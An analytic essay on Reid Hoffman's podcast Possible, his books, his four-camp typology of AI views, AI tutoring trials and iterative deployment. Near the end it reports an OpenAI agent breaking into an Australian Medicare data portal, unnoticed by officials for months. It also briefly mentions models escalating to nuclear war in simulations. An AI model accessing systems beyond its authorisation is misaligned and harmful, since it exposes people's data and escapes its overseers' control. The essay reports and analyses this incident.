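# Reid Hoffman's podcast Possible and the "bloomer" case on AI risk

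## The podcast, its hosts and the two books

*Possible* is a weekly podcast about technology, especially artificial intelligence, that Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger have hosted since March 2023. Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and has since invested in or helped run several AI companies. Finger formerly ran DoSomething.org, an American nonprofit that recruits young people for volunteer campaigns, according to *All episodes*, a listing by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of the industry. She has also worked as Hoffman's chief of staff. In the podcast and two books, *Impromptu* (2023) and *Superagency* (2025), Hoffman argues that AI will probably go well for humanity if people steer it while they build it. He calls people who think this "bloomers", one of four camps he sees in the AI debate.

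### From GPT-4 stories to Reid Riffs

In the first season, every episode came with a short story by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Reid Hoffman called the model "another kind of guest" on his website, and the hosts used its story to prompt the human guest to speculate. When Ariel Ekblaw, who directed a space research programme at MIT, was the guest in May 2023, GPT-4 wrote a story about a futuristic home in the Nevada desert and in space, and a list of space inventions adapted for Earth. Other early guests included the comedian Trevor Noah and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the programme page of KQED, a San Francisco public radio station that airs the show on Sundays.

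A three-part miniseries on AI followed in June and July 2023. Its guests were Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company Inflection with Hoffman; Maja Matarić, who designs robots to help vulnerable people; and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in work and education. By the second season, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024, live exchanges with chatbots had largely replaced the stories. Pi, Inflection's chatbot, explained a protein-folding program during an interview with an oncologist, and Peter Lee of Microsoft had GPT-4 give a second opinion on a patient's symptoms.

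In April 2024 the hosts announced that the show would run all year from 1 May, with Hoffman's own views every other week. In these episodes, called Reid Riffs, Finger questions him on current events. The first came out on 8 May 2024, and riffs have gradually overtaken interviews. The show released 24 of each in 2025, then fourteen riffs and eight interviews in 2026 up to early June. Three of those fourteen riffs were tutorials with Parth Patil, an AI engineer. The show began by collecting other people's hopes and now consists largely of Hoffman's commentary. Podstatus' *Possible* lists 171 episodes as of 25 November 2026, a figure that appears to include trailers, speeches, repeats and episodes borrowed from other podcasts.

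The podcast has kept one question through all these changes. Hoffman (2023) introduces the *Possible* feed by asking, "What if, in the future, everything breaks humanity's way?" Interviews end with a round of rapid-fire questions. In the last one, Hoffman or Finger asks what humanity could achieve in the next fifteen years if everything breaks its way, and what the first step would be.

The question asks guests to assume that things go well and describe what happens then. Even many inspiring answers are therefore not evidence about how likely things are to go well, and someone who gave AI even odds of killing everybody could answer sincerely. The answers do support a different part of Hoffman's case, that humanity would give up something large by holding back. The hosts also ask for a first step, which invites guests to treat the future as something people choose, an idea close to Hoffman's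 talk of steering.

The AI tools used on air have a similar effect, because listeners repeatedly hear a chatbot being useful to somebody interesting. This is decent evidence that current systems help people in supervised, low-stakes conversation, though the producers pick the examples and one of the regular tools came from Hoffman's own company. It is much weaker evidence about systems that act alone or outperform the people supervising them. Some examples are less flattering to the technology. In a March 2026 riff, the hosts discussed research in which leading models kept escalating to nuclear war in simulated crises.

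### Existential risk in the episode feed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who apply the term to AI fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans, fail to give them the right goals, and then find that nobody can correct or stop them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published two public letters that made demands based on this fear. The first appeared in March 2023, within days of the podcast's launch. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The second, from October 2025, had a narrower target and no end date. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially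 all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably.

Show notes, the summaries and topic lists that producers publish with each episode, allow a rough count of how often any of this comes up on *Possible*, though they are no substitute for recordings or transcripts. The notes come from four catalogues: MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Possible* for May 2023 to August 2024, Play Podcasts' *Possible* and Metacast's *Possible* for the period up to June 2025, and Podfriend's *Possible* for the year after that. Notes for the newest entry come from the show's own feed. Together, these sources cover 133 of the 147 items that Play Podcasts lists up to 5 June 2026. The 133 items comprise 61 guest interviews, 51 riffs and 21 others, such as trailers and repeats. The count leaves out most of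 the first season, five weeks in the summer of 2024, and everything since 5 June 2026.

Suppose an item qualifies if its notes mention an existential threat, a pause in AI development, or AI's dangers to, or alignment with, humanity as a whole. Five items do:

- 22 November 2023: an episode borrowed from Hoffman's other podcast, *Masters of Scale*, in which he explains why he did not sign the March 2023 letter.
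- 4 June 2025: an interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari on trust, power and the dangers of AI.
- 11 June 2025: a riff on that interview, including who must make sure that AI is aligned with human values.
- 5 November 2025: a riff in which Hoffman answers new calls for a pause.
- 19 November 2025: an interview with the technology critic Aza Raskin that includes a debate about pause letters.

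That is just under 4 percent. A looser rule that included related subjects would add five more and raise the share to about 7.5 percent: Suleyman comparing AI with nuclear technology, Matarić on "doomsday robots", the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice on the lessons of nuclear agreements, the former diplomat Anja Manuel on bioterrorism, and the riff about simulated nuclear crises.

Both figures are probably too low. The January 2025 interview with Greg Beato, Hoffman's co-author on *Superagency*, doesn't qualify based on its notes, though the book deals at length with people who fear extinction. The total also includes episodes on topics like craft chocolate and professional basketball, where nobody would expect the subject to come up. So the low share is weak evidence that the hosts avoid it. The choice of speakers is more informative. In three of the five items, Hoffman gives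 his own view to Finger or, in the borrowed episode, to a longtime friend. Only Harari and Raskin dissent.

The podcast has interviewed few critics of the industry. On a fairly strict count, they account for five of the 61 interviews, or 8 percent: the journalist Kara Swisher, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney, Harari, and Raskin twice (once about animal communication). A looser count might include the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson or Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. Ten interviews were with executives or directors of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seven of those were with people from companies in which Hoffman has held a stake or a board seat. None of the 61 was with someone who made their name by arguing that AI may destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two eminent computer scientists who warn of this, are mentioned only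 in passing, in the notes for episodes about jobs and drug discovery.

The critics who do appear seem to find the exchange worthwhile. The Center for Humane Technology, which Raskin co-founded, rebroadcast his conversation with the hosts in February 2026. Its staff admitted that the choice might surprise listeners, because they had criticized the "move fast" mentality that Hoffman had championed, but they called both hosts "deeply philosophical about the direction of tech".

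### *Impromptu* and *Superagency*

*Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* came out in March 2023, alongside the podcast, and takes a similar approach. Hoffman had early access to GPT-4 and treated it as a co-author. For each field he covers, such as education, journalism, justice or creative work, he asks the model questions, prints its replies and comments on them. He wanted to show general readers what GPT-4 could do before most of them had tried it. His main claim, reflected in the subtitle, is that AI amplifies human abilities, so people should learn to use it well. One chapter covers the model's tendency to make things up. More than a year later, he was still using the book as a demonstration, and had a copy made with a section written specially for the chef Massimo Bottura, a podcast guest in June 2024.

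*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* followed in January 2025. Hoffman's co-author this time was a human, Beato, a journalist who had been listed in the podcast's credits since the first season. The book makes its argument in conventional chapters, draws heavily on the history of earlier technologies, and aims to persuade a public that had heard two years of warnings. Hoffman and Beato claim that when millions of people gain a powerful technology at the same time, the benefits spread through society even to those who don't use it. They call this "superagency." They also claim that a technology becomes safe through wide release in successive versions.

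*Impromptu* mostly shows what one person can do with a chatbot, while *Superagency* makes an argument about society as a whole. It takes up questions such as regulation and national policy, and it names its opponents and sets out their positions. AI also featured in the book's publicity. A voice actor read the text for the audiobook, and software converted his voice into Hoffman's. The podcast aired the introduction in February 2025 and ended the episode with two AI hosts that Google's NotebookLM had generated from the same text.

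### Hoffman's interests

Hoffman has or once had a stake in much of the industry he discusses. He joined the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009, and show notes from November 2024 still describe him as a partner. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and he joined Microsoft's board the next year. He was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board until March 2023, the month *Possible* and *Impromptu* appeared. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Two years later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and Sean White took over what remained of the company.

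Hoffman's newer ties include Manas AI, which launched in January 2025 and uses AI to discover drugs. He co-founded it with Ujjwal Singh and the oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee, who was a guest on the podcast in 2023. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Hoffman was an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic and had chosen not to stand again for Microsoft's board because he would rather be a founder than "a governance person". *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) confirmed from the company's October proxy statement that Hoffman leaves the board in December 2026.

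A long pause in training the most capable models would plausibly cost Hoffman money. Taken alone, his opinion that a pause would do more harm than good is evidence only to the extent that he would be more likely to voice it if it were true than if it were false. Someone with his holdings might well voice it either way, and to that extent his opinion is worth little as evidence. But his financial interest gives no reason to think that a pause would do more good than harm, so it is a mistake to reject his conclusion because he profits from it.

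The discount for Hoffman's interests also applies only where listeners have to take his word. Lichtenberg, who notes Hoffman's "vested interest" in his views of the AI companies, also reports that Hoffman blames the slump in entry-level hiring mostly on pandemic over-hiring and global turbulence. Hoffman benefits if people believe this, but labour statistics can settle the claim regardless of who makes it. Lichtenberg also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from April 2026 that AI was erasing roughly 16,000 net American jobs a month. When Hoffman vouches for the people who run the laboratories on the basis that he knows them, listeners have nothing to check, so his interests matter a great deal. They may also affect the choice of guests, as the seven interviews with people from companies he had backed or helped to run at least suggest.

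Hoffman's investments are also some evidence that he means what he says. He invested in OpenAI years before ChatGPT made it famous, and he may well have held his views on AI before he had a financial stake in it.

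## The four camps: doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman and Beato begin *Superagency* by sorting people into four camps according to what they expect from AI. A reader's notes on *Superagency*, published in November 2025, give the definitions:

- Doomers believe that, in a worst-case scenario, superintelligent AI systems with the wrong goals might destroy humanity.
- Gloomers believe that doomers distract everyone from nearer risks, such as job losses, disinformation and systemic bias.
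- Zoomers believe that the gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks.
- Bloomers believe that AI can advance human progress, but that people must develop and deploy it mindfully.

Each camp also has a typical policy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of a talk Hoffman gave at the business school on 27 January 2025, doomers think AI should be stopped, while bloomers drive forward and keep "tapping the brakes". *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers* (Grindlinger, 2025), which covers his conversation with Hillary Clinton in New York the next day, reports that gloomers want stringent controls but stop short of rejecting AI, and that zoomers often oppose regulation altogether. Hoffman and Beato write that bloomers are "not unconditionally opposed" to regulation, but think the fastest way to make AI safer is to give many different people access to it.

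*Possible* discussed the four camps on 29 January in *Greg Beato on superagency, AI, and the cognitive industrial revolution* (2025), an episode in which Hoffman appeared as a guest with his co-author. According to the show notes, the definitions begin 23 minutes in and take up about five of the episode's 58 minutes. Besides the two authors, the notes list only Finger, the co-host, and Hoffman's AI avatar. They list no guest from the other three camps who might have accepted or disputed the description.

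### What is a gloomer?

The meaning of "gloomer" varies the most among the four terms. In the book, gloomers argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In the Wharton talk, they expect AI to bring job loss and human displacement. In Bankless' *Superagency*, the page for a podcast interview with Hoffman, they consider such harms inevitable and are resigned to them.

These definitions describe different people. Someone resigned to mass unemployment has little reason to lobby for the stringent controls that Grindlinger's gloomers want, and someone who fears both unemployment and extinction is a gloomer by the Wharton definition but not by the book's. The boundary between gloomers and doomers also varies. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, Hoffman counts among the doomers people who think humans will use AI to wreck society "through jobs".

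Some of this is just because people speak loosely in interviews. But the two main versions need different replies. Labour statistics can help test whether AI destroys jobs, but not whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from people who have lost their jobs.

### Where the labels came from

Most of the words are older than the book. "Doomer" was the name of an online subculture of pessimists about problems such as overpopulation and pollution. "Zoomer" is slang for a member of Generation Z, and internet memes had already given the doomer a cheerful opposite called the "bloomer". In the AI debate, a contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, was contrasting "doomers" with "boosters" by April 2024 and defending the "blasé Boomer". Hoffman and Beato seem to have contributed the full set of four. Their separate word for critics of present harms, "gloomer", improves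 on schemes that have only optimists and doomers, since those critics often have little patience with talk of extinction.

People use "doomer" for anyone who thinks AI might plausibly destroy humanity, for those who think it probably will, and occasionally for those who think nothing can prevent it. In *What the AI debate is really about*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2024) objected that relatively few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label turns a belief into a tribal identity. The book's definition is also broad enough to cover anyone who won't rule out extinction in the worst case, which presumably includes many bloomers.

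The scheme has caught on anyway. McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI* sorted US employees into the four camps by their sentiment about generative AI. Gloomers and bloomers had similar shares, and doomers were a clear minority. But employees' feelings about a tool at work are a poor guide to their views on extinction, so the result is weak evidence of how common the fear of extinction is.

### Three questions on one scale

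The typology conflates three questions. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction? How good will its ordinary effects be if no catastrophe happens? And what should governments and companies do? The table lists some views a person could hold without contradiction.

| Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary effects | Preferred policy | Who might think so |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very good | Prohibit superintelligence, keep narrower AI | A doctor who signs the October 2025 pause letter |
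| High | Very good | Build fast, so that a careful country gets there first | A defence official who fears a rival's AI more |
| Low | Very good | Few or no new rules | A zoomer |
| Low | Very good | Narrow rules against specific harms | A bloomer |
| Low | Bad | Strict rules on use | A gloomer |
| Low | Bad | No new rules | An artist who expects big companies to write them |

The doctor and the official agree on both factual questions, the ordinary effects of AI and catastrophe, but want opposite policies. The same is true of the gloomer and the artist. The zoomer agrees with the doctor only about the ordinary effects and with the gloomer only about catastrophe.

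The answers are related, because someone who comes to think extinction is more likely usually gains a reason to slow down. But support for a policy also depends on whether it would work, which is what the doctor and the official disagree about and what much of Hoffman's own case depends on. In the introduction to the book, available as Porchlight Books' *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, he compares global coordination on technology to herding armed cats. A reader could agree with him about that and still think AI will probably kill everyone.

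Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of the American public lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to act responsibly. At least 21 percent of the public must therefore distrust both the officials to whom gloomers would give more power and the companies to which zoomers would give a free hand. It's hard to say which camp these people belong in.

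### Three hard cases

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI poses a high risk of extinction, but he also expects it to bring great benefits, for instance in medicine. He is one of the interviewees in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's introduction to a set of conversations with worried experts. His view of the risk places him among the doomers, but he sounds like Hoffman on the benefits. Someone who knew him only as a doomer would probably not expect that optimism.

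Dario Amodei is harder to place. He runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable AI models, and he expects enormous benefits from them. Yet in November 2026 he called for a slower pace and delayed the training of his company's next model. In the introduction, Hoffman lists "pauses" among the ways of trying to stop history, which suggests that Amodei is a doomer. But Hoffman has invested in Anthropic, and it would be odd to call Amodei a doomer for a delay of a few weeks while he goes on building. The scheme doesn't settle which camp he belongs in because Hoffman never says how much a bloomer may slow AI down.

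*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides the field differently, using a chart with two axes. The axes measure how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the slowness of organisations.

Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics in the same corner, for people who take the transformation seriously but not the bottlenecks. They argue that both groups assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and that the critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology itself. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner for people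 who take both seriously, where they see few others.

In medicine, for example, enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this point and ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

Hoffman puts doomers and zoomers at opposite ends of his scale, but many of them would be close together on this chart. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that utopians and dystopians both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Hoffman is hard to place on the chart. He told the Wharton audience that the transformation would be faster than anything else in history, which puts him with the company heads. But he also strongly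 emphasises how people adopt and adapt to AI, which brings him closer to Kapoor and colleagues.

The chart captures a disagreement that Hoffman's scale misses, about whether capability or institutions will set the pace of change. If institutions do, then how AI turns out depends heavily on reforms that neither doomers nor zoomers spend much time on. The chart is less useful for thinking about extinction. Clinical trials slow a drug company because the company obeys the law, and a system that had escaped human control might not. Someone could therefore take every bottleneck in medicine seriously and still be a doomer. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading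 AI agents produced.

### The reasonable middle

Critics can fairly complain that Hoffman's categories make his own position look like the sensible one. He told Quartz that doomers and zoomers are "two bracketing concerns" and that bloomers are "a bit less extreme". His definitions also help his case. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he says that bloomers favour "smart risk taking versus blind risk taking". Hardly anybody favours blind risk taking, so this definition describes how people like to see themselves more than it describes a position.

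Being in the middle is also no evidence of being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic doomers, illustrate this in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine one book of stories in which the world's whales dwindle to exactly eight, all purple, and another in which they don't. Nobody should conclude that the truth lies between the two. Critics of present harms make a similar objection. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) say that people who admit the technology's harms but leave room for "responsible" use stand on "untenable middle ground".

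Where the middle lies depends on which camps are included. If Hoffman's four run from doomer through gloomer and bloomer to zoomer, the midpoint falls between gloomer and bloomer. When Hoffman asked Clinton where she stood, she chose that midpoint because she worried about people who "drive off over the cliff".

Hoffman is not the only one to classify the debate in a way that flatters his own side. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the best corner of their own chart, and Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* divides the debate into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and "Skeptics like me". A self-serving classification can still be accurate, but Hoffman's leaves out motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warned that some factions in the debate want revenue and others want national security, and that the public should pay attention to the subtext of their arguments.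 In *Superagency* the camps differ only in outlook, although Hoffman lists his investments in the introduction and acknowledges that some readers will attribute his optimism to them.

A more damaging complaint is that bloomers hold the same views as zoomers but express them more politely. The book's zoomers believe that the gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks, and Hoffman appears to believe this too. In its review, *Superagency*, Kirkus Reviews found the book full of "industry-friendly ideas such as permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors shouldn't need approval before they build. Sternlicht (2023), in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, reported that Hoffman saw AI's risks as mere speed bumps. When Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, asked whether humanity could decide how much pain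 to accept, Hoffman answered that he had never seen a society make such a choice, and that people would build AI anyway.

### Steering, and who does it

In Fast Company's *Reid Hoffman says that AI can give you superpowers*, Hoffman says he is a bloomer and not a zoomer because technology doesn't turn out well unless people steer it. He says people have handled every general-purpose technology since the printing press badly at first, but could handle AI better if they set out to. He told Quartz that the zoomer's faith is close to "techno determinism", and that early versions of a technology are often not very good.

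A zoomer thinks AI will turn out well by default, and a bloomer doesn't. Whether they would act differently depends on what steering involves. Much of what Hoffman describes to AI News is ordinary commerce, in which people use a product or drop it, complain online, and watch companies compete to please them. A zoomer could approve of all that. When the interviewer asked about harms that individual customers can't see, Hoffman said that the book was meant to start a discussion of them, and that people who try ChatGPT mostly don't feel they are losing their agency. His reply doesn't answer the question, because it again relies on what customers notice.

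The camps come apart only over measures that a company might not take to please its customers. Hoffman's remarks suggest at least four:

- **Rules against specific catastrophes.** He told AI News that he supports regulation narrowly aimed at things like terrorism and cybercrime. A bloomer could therefore vote for a law requiring developers to test whether a model helps with either, and a zoomer would probably vote against it.
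- **Measurement.** He wants critics to turn each concern into something they can measure, and wants society to look for a response if the number rises alarmingly. A zoomer would see no need to commit to one.
- **Open models.** He told Goldman that his main worry about freely downloadable models is whether terrorists, criminals or rogue states could easily retrain them, and that nobody yet had the test data. If tests showed that they could, a bloomer would have reason to keep such a model back.
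- **Specialist regulators.** According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato propose oversight bodies that combine technical expertise with legal authority. People who want developers left alone would oppose them.

Bloomers and zoomers would vote the same way on a general pause. They differ mostly on conditional measures, and the conditions are vague. Hoffman gave AI News no figure for how fast a measured harm must grow before it counts as alarming, and he didn't say who would decide. Until he specifies both, a bloomer with a high enough threshold could oppose every restriction that a zoomer opposes.

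## Superagency and safety through iterative deployment

Hoffman wants to steer AI mainly by putting it in many people's hands, and *Superagency* gives two reasons. People gain more control over their lives when a powerful technology spreads widely. Wide use also exposes the technology's faults, so its makers can fix them.

### What a car does for people who don't drive

*What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to Hoffman and Beato's book, defines agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Hoffman thinks most of the common fears about AI, from misused data to lost jobs, are fundamentally fears of losing agency.

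His standard example of superagency is the car. A driver can go where they like. As he explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a doctor with a car can also visit a sick child or grandparent who can't travel. Superagency includes both what each person can do with the technology and what everyone gains because millions of others have it too. The book, as quoted in KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, claims that AI will do for "cognitive mobility" what cars did for physical mobility. A patient who never uses a chatbot might still get a better diagnosis because the doctor used one.

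Other people's driving first helped non-drivers, as in the house-call example, but later often hurt them. House calls became rare in the United States during the twentieth century, partly because most patients could by then drive to the doctor. Shops and jobs also moved to places that people reached by car, so people without cars could end up with fewer choices than before. AI could follow a similar path. A job applicant who uses AI to write better letters has an edge until other applicants do the same, and then anyone who doesn't is at a disadvantage.

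The argument therefore holds only if most people get access to AI, they mostly use it in ways that serve them when free to choose how, and enough of their gains reach other people to outweigh what those people lose.

### AI tutors as a test

Schools are a good place to test these premises, because researchers can randomly give some classes an AI tutor and compare them with the rest. Results from three such trials came out in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers a two-year trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, a tutor that accompanies Khan Academy's online maths exercises. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a trial at a large American public university.

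The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average.

| Trial | Students | How they met the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Teachers planned half of each week's maths lessons around it | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Low-scoring pupils in 18 middle schools | One click away during daily remedial maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths |
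| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors | Access through their course | −0.37 SD in final grades, among sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google funded this test of its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the exams without knowing which pupils had used it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be very small. The university result is also uncertain, because the loss across all courses, not just sections of the same one, was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

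In Tennessee, 96 percent of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in just 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, preferred to "anchor on" a higher figure of 0.14 SD, which estimates the effect of a full year of active participation. That figure combines the effects of the exercises and the tutor, so it doesn't show that the tutor helped.

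The trouble is probably how students use AI tutors, rather than how well the tutors teach. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, and found equivalent gains. But students have to ask for help to get it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

In Sierra Leone, teachers made most of the choices. They set the goals of each lesson, wrote opening prompts, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Pupils were mainly seeking direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations. Teachers also handled the design in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 7,200 students. They built tools such as coaches that ask questions, or simulated clients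 for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations.

These results support part of Hoffman's case. Li and colleagues credit the gains to instructors who adapted AI to their own classes, which fits his view that people should find their own uses for a technology instead of following a central plan. But trained teachers did the adapting, not the students whose agency was supposed to grow. In the Tennessee trial, students decided for themselves whether to ask for help, and most rarely did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the trials differed in age group, subject and country, and Li and colleagues gave their instructors considerable technical support.

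The benefits were also uneven, as pupils in Sierra Leone who started with stronger maths gained more. A linear estimate puts the gain at about 0.45 SD for pupils who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 SD for those who started one below. In the American university trial, estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to college. Wide access doesn't by itself produce the "equitable" access that Hoffman and Beato call for.

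None of the trials measured whether benefits spread to people who didn't use the tutor, the premise that separates superagency from ordinary usefulness. The closest thing to evidence comes from teachers in Sierra Leone, who said Gemini had expanded their own knowledge and shown them new ways to teach familiar topics. If those gains last, later pupils could benefit without using a tablet, much as patients benefit when their doctor has a car.

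### Release, repair, release again

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for its way of releasing products. A company releases an early version, and many people use it, often in ways the company never thought of. Some of those uses reveal faults. The company fixes the faults it learns about, releases a new version, and repeats the process. Hoffman and Beato prefer this to a master plan because nobody can foresee every consequence of a new technology, and a company that expects to revise its product can change direction when the evidence changes.

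Khanmigo is a fairly typical example. Khan Academy released it in 2023 and learned over time that most students ignored it. In January 2026 it made the tutor open by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded. In Tennessee, pupils who were active in the programme practised for 48 minutes a week that spring, up from 42 the previous autumn, but still had only about 2.6 chats a week. Khan Academy has since introduced a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice. The method worked in the sense that Khan Academy found a fault and kept trying to fix it, but the process took three years, and the fault did little harm during that time.

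The book goes further, claiming that innovation is itself a form of safety. Hoffman told AI News that cars can go faster today partly because they have better brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts. "Innovation isn't just unsafe, it actually leads to safety," he said. So restricting a technology to keep people safe could also hold back inventions that would make it safer.

This is right about where safety devices come from, but inventing a device doesn't put it in every car. American road death rates rose in the early 1960s while Detroit carmakers' profits were also rising, and Congress passed a federal safety law only in 1966, almost six decades after the Model T went on sale. Hoffman acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations that the car industry resisted seat belts, and said society was right to insist on them. The example therefore supports innovation followed by compulsion, but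 it offers little evidence about what companies do when nobody compels them.

### When the method works

Iterative deployment can make a technology safer only if someone notices the harm and reports it to people who can fix the fault before the next version brings new ones. The harm must also be limited enough for society to absorb while learning from it. Car crashes meet these conditions quite well. They are hard to miss, police and insurers record them, engineers have years to improve the next model, and each crash kills a limited number of people.

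Harm from AI can be much harder to see. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. While they practised, those students would have seen only the improvement. Benefits can be hard to see too. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose, but students' satisfaction with their courses didn't detectably change. A company that relied on its users' reactions could therefore have missed both effects.

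Controlled trials were needed to find these effects, and wide use doesn't automatically produce such trials. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that every university and instructor is now running a loose experiment with AI, but that it is difficult to draw general lessons from choices that depend so much on each teacher's circumstances. Trials are also slow compared with how quickly the products change. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the last three weeks of teaching in the Sierra Leone trial, and published the results about six months later.

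A breach in Australia in June 2026 tested the other conditions. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

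The harm does seem to have been limited, so a defender of iterative deployment could say that the breach taught a useful lesson without doing much damage. But the government learned of it three months late. Either OpenAI knew about the breach in June and failed to report it promptly, or it failed to notice that its own agent had broken into a government system. Meanwhile, officials were unaware of a problem that they might have helped to repair. The breach also fits badly with the idea of individual choice. Technology that benefits people who don't use it can also harm them, and Australians with Medicare records had not chosen to try OpenAI's agent.

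Anthropic had already departed from wide release that April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations to secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

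The case for this order is that most of the faults were in other people's software. Anthropic could change its own model quickly, but it couldn't patch the programs the model might help someone attack. An immediate public release would have given attackers and defenders the same starting time, and an attacker needs only one system that defenders haven't yet repaired. The evidence that the danger justified the delay is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

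Hoffman could fairly describe the Mythos release as iterative deployment with a small first step. He has always wanted protection against hackers who might take down a power grid. But Anthropic acted on what it expected the model to do in public, before the public had used it. That decision is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that broad access is the fastest route to safety. It suggests that the first group of users should sometimes be small, and that someone has to decide when.

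Some releases cannot be repaired. A company can update a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Hoffman, who worries about terrorists retraining open models, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he didn't want one "running around" that gives advice on making anthrax. People who fear extinction have in mind the extreme case, a harm that leaves nobody able to try again.

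### Harm data that only companies hold

In a November 2025 conversation, a dispute about suicide led Hoffman and Aza Raskin to discuss the problem of noticing harm. Hoffman guessed that good research would show that today's AI had prevented more suicides than it had caused, because companies train their systems to support someone who is depressed late at night. He compared AI to a vaccine that harms five people in a million and saves five thousand. The Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP* gives the full conversation.

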